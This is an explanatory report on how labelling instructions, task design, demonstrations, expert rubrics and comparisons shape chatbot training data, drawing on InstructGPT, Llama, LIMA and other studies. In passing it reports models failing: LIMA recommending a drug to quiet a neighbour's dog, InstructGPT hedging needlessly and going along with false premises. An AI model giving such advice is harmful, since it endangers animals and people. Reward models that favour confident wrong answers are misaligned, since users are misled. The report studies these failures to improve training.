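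Dai and colleagues compared separate judgements of helpfulness and safety with single overall verdicts, using answers from their first round of training. Labellers agreed with each other on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of the safety judgements, but on only 61.7% of the overall verdicts. When researchers checked a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgements and less than 80% of the overall verdicts. A model trained on the overall verdicts became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of a model trained on the separate judgements.

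Labellers may also think harder when asked one question at a time. *The Science of Data Collection* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) cites an experiment in which labellers gave two labels for the same item. Models trained on the labels performed better when the two questions appeared on separate screens rather than on one.

DeepMind divided the task more finely for its chatbot Sparrow, writing rules for good conversation and asking labellers about each one separately (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Labellers find it easier to decide whether an answer breaks a particular rule than whether it is harmful in general, and the developer learns which rule the chatbot broke. However, every rule adds a question. Dai and colleagues also tested a training signal modelled on Sparrow's, using a classifier that only predicts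 whether an answer is safe. This signal improved harmlessness much less than their cost model, which had learned from rankings as well as safety labels.

Dividing a judgement into parts and recombining them by formula is risky. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple codes, including a policy for school meals and a list of dogs that a block of flats would not allow. One group of people marked whether each item had certain features, such as a high sugar content, and the researchers counted any such feature as a violation. Another group read the rule and said directly whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group judged every item.

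The labels from people who only marked features implied more violations, although the two groups' results should logically match. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap remained when the researchers told the people marking features what setting the items were for. Models trained on the feature labels also found violations too often. They lost as much accuracy as if the researchers had corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their verdict could harm someone, but see less need for it when they are only describing what is there.

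The safety label in Safe RLHF follows a similar formula, since a risk in any of the 14 categories makes an answer unsafe. A model trained on it could be more cautious than the labellers would be if asked directly whether an answer was acceptable. The experiment didn't test chatbot answers, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. A project can check by asking labellers directly whether a sample of its answers is acceptable and comparing their responses with the safety labels.

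### How wording affects labels and models

The wording of instructions to labellers may change a model's behaviour. In the best-known example, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that telling labellers to reward humility made InstructGPT hedge when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. The reward model receives only the labellers' choices, not the reason for the instruction, so it may learn to give higher scores to qualifications of any kind.

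A more careful instruction would be to reward hedging only where a well-informed person would be unsure, with the pumpkin prompt as an example of misplaced hedging. Ouyang and colleagues proposed collecting more data on prompts chosen to provoke such faults. They report no comparison with a model whose labellers never received the original instruction, so its effect is only suspected. They also wrote that the effects of different instructions on labels and models needed more study.

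Some later experiments varied the wording directly. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a simple game in which a vehicle gains or loses points as it moves towards a goal. The players then compared pairs of routes. The researchers asked one group of nine which route they preferred, another which had "better immediate outcomes", and a third which reflected "better decision-making". These standards can conflict, because a route may gain points now while taking the vehicle away from its goal.

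Asking about immediate outcomes caused a small but statistically significant shift in people's choices towards the route with more points. Asking about decision-making caused a smaller shift that could have been due to chance. In a second version of the game, with random events and ten people per group, one of the new questions significantly moved people towards a standard the researchers hadn't intended. Teaching people to calculate the intended quantity had a clearer effect when they judged routes in the same game. Changing a question is therefore easy, but its effect is hard to predict, at least in groups this small and on a task so different from judging chatbot answers.

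*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a test closer to chatbot training. The same labellers judged three comparable sets of answers. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines and notes on each prompt, such as how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain, the gain was 1.1 points. When they could also use search engines and strong language models, it was 3.2 points. The labellers got the guidelines and notes together, so the test doesn't show how much the guidelines contributed. But it suggests that labellers need a way to check facts even more than they need written guidance.

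Examples can have a strong influence too, especially on people who write text. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for which workers had written questions or other test items. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one pattern of words, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the workers' items. In one dataset about how long events last, every example began with "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although workers could have written "for how much time" or "what is the duration of".

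To check that the examples were responsible, Parmar and colleagues collected new items for two of the datasets without showing workers any examples. The pattern became much less common. Giving more examples didn't necessarily help, because they often resembled each other. The researchers recommend building up a varied collection of examples and showing each worker a different random selection. Variety matters most for demonstrations, because if every sample answer in the instructions opens by praising the question, the finished chatbot may well do the same.

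### Testing and revising the document

Many labellers won't read the instructions closely. Eckman and colleagues point out that people answering surveys tend to skip instructions and ignore definitions, especially when they think they already know what a term means. Nearly everyone thinks they know what "helpful" means, so a project should put its definition on the screen where labellers make their choice.

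Survey researchers spend weeks or months testing their questions and rewording them until most people understand them the same way. They then try the survey on a small group before launching it. Eckman and colleagues recommend the same for labelling instructions. Even Mercor's guide would have benefited from testing, which would probably have revealed that the good and bad examples of clear language in its sample style guide are identical.

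Testing won't catch every problem, so the document has to change during the project. The InstructGPT researchers revised theirs when labellers found it confusing or inconsistent, and as they themselves came to understand what they wanted to measure. They also changed which questions they asked about each prompt, so some prompts in the dataset lack answers to some questions.

Mercor recommends a shared spreadsheet where labellers report unclear cases and the project's leaders record their decisions. If decisions stay in a chat channel, people who join later will struggle to find them. Common questions then go into the instructions. Mercor also advises numbering each version of the instructions and storing that number with every finished task.

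Suppose a project decides in March that labellers should no longer favour hedged answers when a question is simple. Without version numbers on the guidelines, a reviewer might penalise labellers for following the old rule in February, and the developer might train a model on a mix of labels from both standards. It also helps to record which rule a labeller relied on, because the project could then redo only the labels that depended on the hedging rule. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that labellers rarely record this and proposes storing the relevant guidelines with each label.

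Developers now publish some of their standards. Mercor recommends OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, as an outstanding example of a style guide. Publication lets users see and dispute OpenAI's aims, though labellers may still need more specific guidance for their task.

A rubric can define what counts as a good answer to a single prompt. But Balagopalan and colleagues found that adding up a rubric's points can give a different result from a person's judgement of the whole answer. Before relying on a rubric, a project should have people compare some of the answers directly and check whether the scores put them in the same order.

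## Working out what the user wanted, and handling unclear tasks

Before labellers can apply any instructions, they have to work out what the user wanted, usually from a prompt that somebody else wrote. Customers wrote about four-fifths of the prompts that OpenAI used to train the InstructGPT reward model, typing them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. Ouyang and colleagues say that labellers couldn't see the context in which anyone would use the answers.

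The prompts in that training set were often short. Half had 64 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one), and a quarter had 20 or fewer. The researchers' invented but realistic examples include "start with where" and a prompt that just repeats "I like to play Call of Duty" four times. Labellers tagged 7.9% of the training prompts as ambiguous, or about 2,600 prompts if that rate held for the whole set.

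The same lack of context led OpenAI to drop the "potentially harmful" label, which required labellers to guess how someone would use an answer. Guessing was harder with Playground prompts because they came from customers trying out a model rather than from finished products.

### InstructGPT's rules for inferring intent

The InstructGPT instructions describe three ways a user may specify a task. The user may state it directly, as in "Write a story about a wise frog." They may give examples, such as several film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by an unlabelled one for the model to label. Or they may write the start of a text, such as "There once was a wise frog named Julius", for the model to continue. About 16% of the reward model's training prompts were of this last type. An answer that compliments the user on the sentence about Julius instead of continuing the story has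 missed the task, even if it is well written.

A good answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it wrongly. If someone asks how long bread dough should rise in the freezer, they almost certainly mean the fridge.

Going beyond the user's words in this way is consistent with the rules against inventing circumstances or assuming an American user, as long as the prompt contains evidence for the guess. Dough barely rises in a freezer, so the question itself suggests a slip. But an email the user has received doesn't show whether they are free next weekend, and "football" shouldn't automatically be taken to mean American football.

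If a prompt is too confusing, the instructions count it as helpful to ask for clarification and explain what is confusing, but they don't specify how confusing a prompt has to be. All 19 labellers who answered OpenAI's satisfaction survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but the labellers couldn't know how often they had guessed a customer's intention correctly.

### What each choice does to the dataset

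Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to skip very unclear tasks, and the labelling screen had a "Skip" button next to "Submit". Lambert's 2023 instructions let labellers skip a prompt on an unfamiliar topic or do "some light research", for instance if they had to judge a conversation between Harry Potter and Hermione but didn't know the characters. Labellers may also be able to mark a tie, leave a comment, or escalate the task. The best option depends on why the task is unclear.

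Suppose a user asks, "How long is a football game?" One answer gives 90 minutes and the other gives 60 minutes of play in four quarters. Research can't settle which sport this user meant. Under OpenAI's rule, the labeller should avoid assuming the American game. Without such a rule, the choice may mostly reflect which sport the labeller grew up with. Skipping the prompt removes an example of ambiguity from the data, and so does marking a tie, because OpenAI left ties out of the reward model's training. Lambert's eight-point slider has no midpoint, so a labeller has to enter a tie as an arbitrary slight preference for one answer. It is more useful for the labeller to comment that a better answer would cover both sports, so that the project can add such an answer and collect the ranking again.

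A prompt can also be strange without being unclear. OpenAI asked InstructGPT, "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" The model offered several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The instructions already cover such questions, because a truthful answer rejects a false premise, so a labeller needn't skip them as nonsense. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT went along with false premises because few of its training prompts contained them. They don't attribute the shortage to skipping, but skipping these prompts would make it worse. If every answer accepts the premise, marking a tie gives the reward model nothing to learn from, so the labeller should ask for an answer that rejects it. A labeller who thinks the user was joking should say so in a comment, or a reviewer may mistake their choice for carelessness.

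In a third case, the request is clear but the labeller can't judge the answers. For example, a user pastes in a program and asks why it crashes. One answer gives the right reason in one sentence, and the other gives a wrong reason confidently and at length. A labeller who can't program could try to research the problem. Otherwise they should pass the task to a programmer, which costs more but keeps the prompt in the dataset with a reliable label.

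If the project makes non-programmers choose anyway, the damage depends on how they choose. Suppose 90% of programmers would prefer the correct answer. The reward model's formula then gives the following gaps between the two answers' scores.

| Who makes the comparisons | Share preferring the correct answer | Score gap in favour of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 90% | 2.20 |
| Half programmers, half people guessing at random | 70% | 0.85 |
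| Half programmers, half people of whom 70% fall for the confident answer | 60% | 0.41 |
| Only people of whom 70% fall for the confident answer | 30% | −0.85 |

Random guesses narrow the gap in votes between the better and worse answers but don't reverse it, so a project can compensate by collecting more labels. But if labellers share a bias towards confident answers, more labels only strengthen the reward model's preference for the wrong answer.

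Skipping avoids this noise but changes which prompts are left. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 prompts need specialist knowledge, and labellers skip 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Specialist prompts fall from 10% of the data to 2.3%. The reward model is then trained on few specialist examples, but it still has to score answers to specialist questions when developers use it to train the language model. If labellers also skip during the final evaluation, the result covers only the prompts they felt able to judge.

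Some projects rely on several people who each know a little. *Beyond Facts* (2025), a study of language models that misread what a query asks for, used five paid students to judge answers on a wide range of topics. No student could know every subject, so they could use online research tools, and the majority's verdict was final. When a question has two possible answers and five people make mistakes independently, the majority is right 68% of the time if each person is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore helps only if people do better than chance, and on a hard question the research tools may matter more than the vote.

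### The dispute over skipping at Google

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change in the rules for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, contractors were originally to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. Under the new guidelines, they could no longer skip prompts because they needed specialist knowledge, and had to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and evaluating it required special consent forms. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to give the prompt to "someone better".

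Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It also said that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work.

A rater who knows no chemistry can still see that an answer ignored a request for a table. To record that without guessing at accuracy, the rater needs a form with separate questions about format and accuracy, and the option to leave the accuracy question blank. If the form asks only for one overall score, a fluent wrong answer may score well, and a note that the rater couldn't check accuracy will help only if someone reads it and discounts the score.

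The second part is weaker, because a company that measures its systems with unreliable ratings may keep the wrong changes even if it never trains on the ratings. Google also pointed to its new FACTS Grounding benchmark, which tests whether answers accurately reflect the material supplied with a question. That is useful for checking summaries, but many specialist questions come without such material.

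### Project Lily

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked documents to describe a newer project in which OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractor then writes a summary of what they believe the user wants, before rating and critiquing a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated.

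The summary lets a reviewer see how the contractor understood the prompt. If a contractor writes that the user wants the length of an American football game and then prefers the answer of 60 minutes, the reviewer can tell that the contractor made a different assumption rather than a factual mistake. Writing the summary before rating may also make contractors less likely to adopt the interpretation in the most persuasive answer.

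Some of these contractors have more context than the InstructGPT labellers did. Cox reports that a "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt. It describes what the person has used ChatGPT for before and, in some cases, where they live. Knowing that the user lives in Texas, for example, makes the football question much easier to interpret.

Having contractors read users' conversations reduces users' privacy. The dashboard hides usernames, and OpenAI says it first runs conversations through a model that removes personal information, but acknowledges that the model can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references. Cox saw prompts in which users had asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, and someone who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor reading them. Under the guidelines, contractors should escalate tasks that contain personal information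 or raise possible safety concerns. This escalation is meant to protect people and may not help establish what the user wanted.

### How well labellers can stand in for users

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller's reading of a prompt may differ from what the user intended, but they didn't measure how often this happened. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test language models, gives some idea of how hard it is to judge on someone else's behalf. Its annotators compared answers about code on seven dimensions from the point of view of an invented user, and called the work "difficult" and "exhaustive". Several admitted that they sometimes skimmed long answers and used rules of thumb to choose between them. The problem was worst when prompts included the user's particular requirements, because those prompts and their answers tended to be longer. Extra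 context can therefore make labellers less likely to read carefully, even though they know more about the user.

A project can measure the gap between what users meant and what labellers think they meant by asking the users. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) collected ratings from people who had taken part in a conversation, then had three outsiders rate some of the same conversations "as if they were the users". An AI developer could do something similar on a small scale by asking willing users what they had meant and comparing their replies with labellers' summaries.

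No labeller could match users perfectly, because users don't always agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which of two answers they would prefer to receive. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, including 74% of those where they had first called one answer much better and 59% of those where they had called it slightly better.

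This result implies a rough ceiling. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability q each time. Two separate choices then match with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. A labeller who always knew the person's usual favourite would still match any single choice only 80% of the time. If people are firmer about some pairs than others, the ceiling is somewhat lower. Ten people are too few to fix the number precisely, but a project that finds 75% agreement between labellers and users may have little left to gain from better guessing.

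### Clarifying questions or direct answers

A model can sometimes avoid guessing by asking the user what they meant, but it often doesn't. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked whether it was ambiguous, but overwhelmingly gave a direct answer when asked to answer that kind of question. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification.

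One possible cause is that labellers usually judge only the model's next message, as Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. Labellers then compare a complete answer based on a guess with a question that hasn't yet given the user anything. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that labellers favour the complete answer as a result.

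The researchers propose that labellers reply to the clarifying question and read the model's next answer before making the comparison. Suppose that, of five labellers given the football question, three mean association football and two mean American football. A direct answer of 90 minutes satisfies only the first three. Asking which sport they mean can satisfy all five, provided the model then answers correctly, so the clarifying question is preferred. If all five had meant association football, the direct answer would have satisfied everyone too. The researchers decide ties in favour of the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask needless questions.

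Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this on factual questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used F1, a score that rises when a system finds more of the answers that different users expected and gives fewer wrong ones. Models trained with the new labels scored 4 to 5% higher than models trained with ordinary ones, and were better at deciding when to ask. These results give some support to the suspicion about labelling, but language models simulated all the users. Human labellers might judge the longer exchanges differently, and the method takes more of their time.

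Labellers may also be used to guessing in their own conversations, and so may not think to reward a model for checking what the user meant. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) looked at a task in which one person built a structure from another's instructions. Builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording. One builder who was told to do "the same thing" carried on without asking, then found that a lot of the work had to be mirrored. A language model given the same instruction first asked about the direction of the mirroring.

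People can become less careful when reading an AI assistant's answer if it has first asked them clarifying questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. Half first answered two clarifying questions from an AI assistant. Each person saw one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. In the smart lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves. A faulty answer could match that preference but miss the requirement to have the lock installed within a week.

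People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time checking the answers they received and more often accepted them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered than in a part that no question had. The answers they received were also tailored to their replies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a more personal answer.

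The participants were acting as users, but a labeller who replies to a clarifying question before judging the final answer is in much the same position. A project that collects comparisons this way could ask a second labeller, who took no part in the exchange, to check the final answer against the user's full original request.

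## Collecting demonstrations

Labellers wrote 11,295 of the training prompts for InstructGPT's demonstrations, nearly nine-tenths of the total, and customers wrote the other 1,430. Labellers also wrote all the answers. For the comparisons, customers wrote most of the prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues had little choice but to start with prompts that labellers made up. Customers rarely gave GPT-3 instructions, because it often failed to follow them. Someone who wanted film ideas might instead type "indie movie ideas:" and the first few entries of a list, for the model to continue. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on the labellers' prompts, released it for testing in early 2021, and then collected prompts from the customers who tried it.

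### Prompts written by labellers

Labellers wrote three kinds of prompt. For plain prompts, they invented any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For prompts with examples, they wrote an instruction and several pairs of queries and answers. They based the remaining prompts on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. To protect the applicants' anonymity, one labeller first turned the applications into vague tasks, and other labellers then wrote prompts to fit them. If a bakery had wanted help with complaints about its wedding cakes, the task might have become "reply to an unhappy customer".

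The researchers could make several demonstrations from one set of examples. Suppose the instruction is to give the sentiment of a tweet, and a labeller writes five tweets and marks each as positive or negative. The researchers could make five demonstrations from these, each showing four of the marked tweets and asking about the fifth. The 11,295 prompts therefore covered fewer than 11,295 distinct tasks.

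Many of the answers were also very short. Labeller-written prompts had a median length of 324 tokens and their answers a median of 18, partly because a prompt with examples can be long but need only a one-word answer. For customers' prompts, the medians were 67 and 39.

### From prompt to accepted answer

OpenAI described its checks on written work more fully in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained models to summarise novels by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. A labeller received a passage of about 600 tokens, along with summaries of what came before. Reading it took about two and a half minutes, and writing the summary took about four.

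The guidelines called for summaries that included everything important and nothing trivial, were faithful to the passage, and made sense on their own. Summaries of longer stretches of text were also supposed to describe larger themes instead of listing events. Labellers wrote in the present tense and put anything they were unsure about in square brackets.

In Wu and colleagues' project, a second labeller often gave detailed feedback on a labeller's work, and the first labeller then had a chance to respond. For example, a labeller might read a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, and write that he proposes marriage. Wu and colleagues' model made this mistake, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that he was inviting her to dance. The second labeller might point out the error, and the first could reply that the passage doesn't mention dancing.

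Both would have a point, because the guidelines told labellers to judge a summary only against the text they were given. They could agree on "He asks for her hand [maybe for a dance]". Without the reply, the reviewer might have added a fact the model couldn't have known from its input. Training on many such corrections could teach the model to make things up. Wu and colleagues don't explain who made the final decision if the two labellers still disagreed.

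InstructGPT candidates received a single score from 1 to 7 for each trial demonstration, but the book project's labellers rated finished summaries on each criterion as well as overall. The best human summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant* averaged 7.0 for accuracy, 6.7 for coverage, 5.7 for coherence and 3.0 for abstraction. Its overall score was 6.3, higher than the 5.6 average of those four, because labellers could decide how much abstraction mattered. A writer can see what to improve from the separate scores but not from the overall one.

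According to *Llama 2* (2023), labellers wrote both the prompts and the answers for the demonstrations used to train Meta's Llama 2 chatbot. A separate team of content managers then approved, edited or rejected each demonstration. An answer had to fit the conversation so far, follow the prompt's instructions, contain no writing errors and avoid prohibited content, such as help with crimes.

One of Meta's demonstrations answers a request for a poem to help the user remember the first ten chemical elements, with a line for each. If the labeller had misspelt "fluorine", the reviewer could have fixed it and approved the poem. If the labeller had squeezed the ten elements into four lines, the poem would have needed major changes, so the reviewer would have rejected it and explained in written feedback that the user wanted one line each.

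The reviewers' list of four conditions didn't mention factual accuracy, although Meta had told labellers to write truthful answers. A poem warning that helium catches fire could have met all four. Reviewers need an explicit instruction to check facts, especially when good writing makes errors easy to miss.

### A few careful demonstrations or many ordinary ones

Careful writing and review cost money, so a project has to choose between a small set of checked demonstrations and a larger set of ordinary ones. In an early comparison, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. Labellers rated both models slightly below one trained on OpenAI's roughly 13,000 demonstrations.

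The researchers suggested that the public collections contained too many tasks whose answers a program could easily check. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The smaller set may therefore have done better partly because it resembled real use, not only because people had written it carefully.

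In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how small a set of demonstrations could be. They trained a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples and used no comparisons. They wrote 200 of the examples themselves and took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from an existing dataset. The prompts were varied, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for example, the researchers kept highly rated answers of moderate length and removed any written in the first person.

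Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. LIMA also tended to do better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples generated by another model.

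To find out why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues trained smaller models on different sets and had GPT-3.5 grade their answers from 1 to 6. Models trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about half a point higher than models trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Training on varied Stack Exchange questions also led to higher scores than training on wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Increasing the amount of filtered data up to 16-fold made no clear difference to the scores. But the filter selected for style as well as quality, so the half-point gain may partly come from the answers sounding alike.

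Adding a few demonstrations could have a large effect. LIMA was first trained without any conversations, and it failed in 15 of 42 conversational turns. After the researchers retrained it with 30 added dialogues, it failed in one of 46. But 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing a request were not enough to make it reliably safe. When a user asked what to put in the food of a neighbour's dog to keep the dog quiet, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

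Meta reached a similar conclusion later in 2023. It set aside millions of third-party examples, which it considered too low in quality and variety, and used fewer, better ones commissioned from vendors, stopping at 27,540 demonstrations. It reports that results "notably improved" but gives no figures. Data from different vendors led to markedly different models, so using vendors did not guarantee quality.

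Meta also compared 180 of the human demonstrations with answers from the model trained on them, and found that the model's answers were often about as good. It concluded that labellers' time would be better spent on comparisons. A model trained on demonstrations struggles to outdo the labellers it imitates and, as Meta pointed out, also learns from their bad demonstrations.

Wu and colleagues measured the trade-off between demonstrations and comparisons for summaries of short passages. Training on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data in each case, the mixture was significantly better. Comparisons also took about a third as long to collect, so after the first several thousand demonstrations, an hour spent collecting comparisons improved the model more than an hour spent collecting demonstrations.

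Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from its initial training on text, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on tasks with objective scores, including mathematics and programming, using several sizes of Llama and Mistral models. Performance kept rising with the number of examples according to a power law:

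score = a × n^b

where n is the number of examples and a and b are constants for the task and model. If b were 0.1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples would raise a score of 40% to about 50%, and another rise of the same proportion would take 100,000. Raghavendra and colleagues called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

The two results are compatible, because LIMA's human judges compared whole answers, and style strongly affects such judgements. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) summarises the later work as showing that style stops improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. In its own experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, a few demonstrations were enough to teach the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

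Recent work also suggests that a project should test small sets first. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of extracting shared and conflicting information from texts, a quarter of the training data gave most of the improvement. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning examples matter more than their number, and that adding examples sometimes makes a model worse.

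A few hundred carefully written demonstrations may be enough to teach a tone or layout, as long as the prompts are varied. Teaching a difficult skill takes more examples or another kind of training. To check whether more demonstrations would help, a team can train on a quarter, half and all of its first batch, and order more only if the results are still improving.

### Writing from scratch or editing a draft

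Labellers can also edit an answer that a model has drafted. To train the part of Llama 3 that interprets images, Meta made a small set of examples in which people or its best models rewrote and verified every answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training on this set significantly improved human ratings without lowering test scores. The result doesn't show whether human or model rewriting worked better, because the set included both.

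Editing a model's draft takes less typing than writing from scratch, but a fluent draft may persuade the editor that a false statement is true. Suppose 20 in 100 drafts contain an error, compared with 10 in 100 answers written from scratch. An editor who catches half of the model's errors and adds none leaves 10, the same number as a writer, while one who catches 80% leaves four.

Errors that remain after people edit a model's drafts may do more damage than errors in demonstrations people write themselves. Ten people writing about ten medicines will probably make unrelated mistakes, whereas a model may make the same mistake about one medicine in every draft. A new model trained on those drafts is more likely to learn a repeated mistake.

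Having other models check the draft may not solve this. *WCXB* (2026) describes preparing the correct answers for a test of extracting the main text from web pages. Claude wrote the drafts, scripts checked their format, and Claude Opus agents reviewed each one four times. A human then reviewed the changes, settled disagreements between the agents and made a final quality check. If the drafting model and all four agents had the same blind spot, no disagreement would have alerted the human to it.

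*XL²Bench* (2024), a test of how well models understand very long texts, acknowledges that using model-written material limits the test to the model's quality. Such material made up no more than 30% of the test. People checked it for inconsistencies with the source, such as a character from the wrong novel. When they found one, they asked the model to try again, and they wrote the answer themselves if it still failed. This procedure depends on people noticing the error. It is still unclear how often editors of chatbot demonstrations notice errors, so a project should have a few people answer a sample of the prompts without seeing the drafts, then compare the errors in their answers with those in the edited drafts.

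A model's draft can be better training material than human writing. The survey of reasoning data cites a study in which reasoning steps paraphrased by a model worked better than manually written ones, even when the paraphrases contained errors. It suggests that training may work better when the text resembles what the model would produce. In related work, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*. They found that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, often predicted the value of training data better than the data's similarity to the final test did. A wrong dose in a medical answer still needs correcting, because a user may act on it.

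### Tasks, reference answers and rubrics from experts

Vendors sell their experts' written work as human expertise, so they forbid the experts to use AI for it. A piece of writing now takes longer than it used to, according to Dzieza's interviews with these workers, in the Chinese version by 科技迷M. One of them, Katya, had a first project for Mercor that involved several hundred people, and each task took hours. They wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal.

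On other projects, vendors divide the work. One person may write a rubric, a second may grade it, and a third may use it to write a reference answer, which the industry calls a "golden output". Some workers also explain every step behind their answer in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud, so that a model can learn from the reasoning.

Developers often want only tasks that their models can't yet do. Workers call these "stumpers" and find them hard to write because models fail in unexpected places. A model might solve an advanced physics problem but give directions that involve changing between two railway lines that don't meet.

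For the most elaborate tasks, professionals act out the work of a whole office. Dzieza describes teams with their own email accounts and calendars that produced a hundred or more documents about an invented business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. Another team used the documents to write tasks that a model failed, along with rubrics and reference answers. A rubric for the mining company might add points for using the electricity price in the latest contract and deduct points for using an older price from a board presentation. The reference answer helps check the rubric, because if it scores low, one of the two must be wrong.

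Other workers review what the experts submit, but vendors disclose little about how. *Beyond Single Frames* (2025), a test of how well models understand sequences of images, gives a fuller account of one review process. Two inspectors checked each annotation and sent it back to be redone if both rejected it. If this happened twice, the researchers dropped the images from that task. Three examiners later voted on each remaining annotation, and the researchers checked a random 10%.

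If every reviewer independently noticed 80% of faulty annotations, about 4% of the faulty annotations would get past both the inspectors and the vote. The real figure was probably higher, because some inspectors also served as examiners and all the reviewers can miss a fault that is hard to see.

Stumpers need particularly careful review, because selecting tasks that a model fails also selects tasks with wrong reference answers. Suppose experts write 1,000 tasks and get the reference answer wrong in 50. A model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly, so it fails 95 of them. It also appears to fail the 50 faulty tasks, because its answers don't match the wrong references. The project keeps these 145 "difficult" tasks, and more than a third of them have wrong reference answers, compared with 5% of the original 1,000. A second expert should solve each stumper without seeing the reference answer,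 and the project should keep it only once the two experts agree on the solution.

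## Collecting comparisons, and the errors careful labellers share

Before collecting comparisons, a project has to design the screen that labellers use. The screen can show two answers or several, collect choices or scores, and allow or forbid ties. The design affects how much information an hour of labelling produces. Attentive labellers with good instructions still tend to make some of the same mistakes, and the design does less to solve this harder problem.

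### Two answers or several

Labellers have to read and understand the prompt before judging anything, and showing more answers spreads that effort over more comparisons. For this reason, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to choose the best of four answers in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project. Each choice gives three comparisons, between the best answer and each of the others, but doesn't show how the other three rank. The InstructGPT labellers ranked the whole set of four to nine answers.

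| Task | Answers to read | Pairs settled | Information, in yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick the best of four | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank four | 4 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Rank nine | 9 | 36 | 18.5 |

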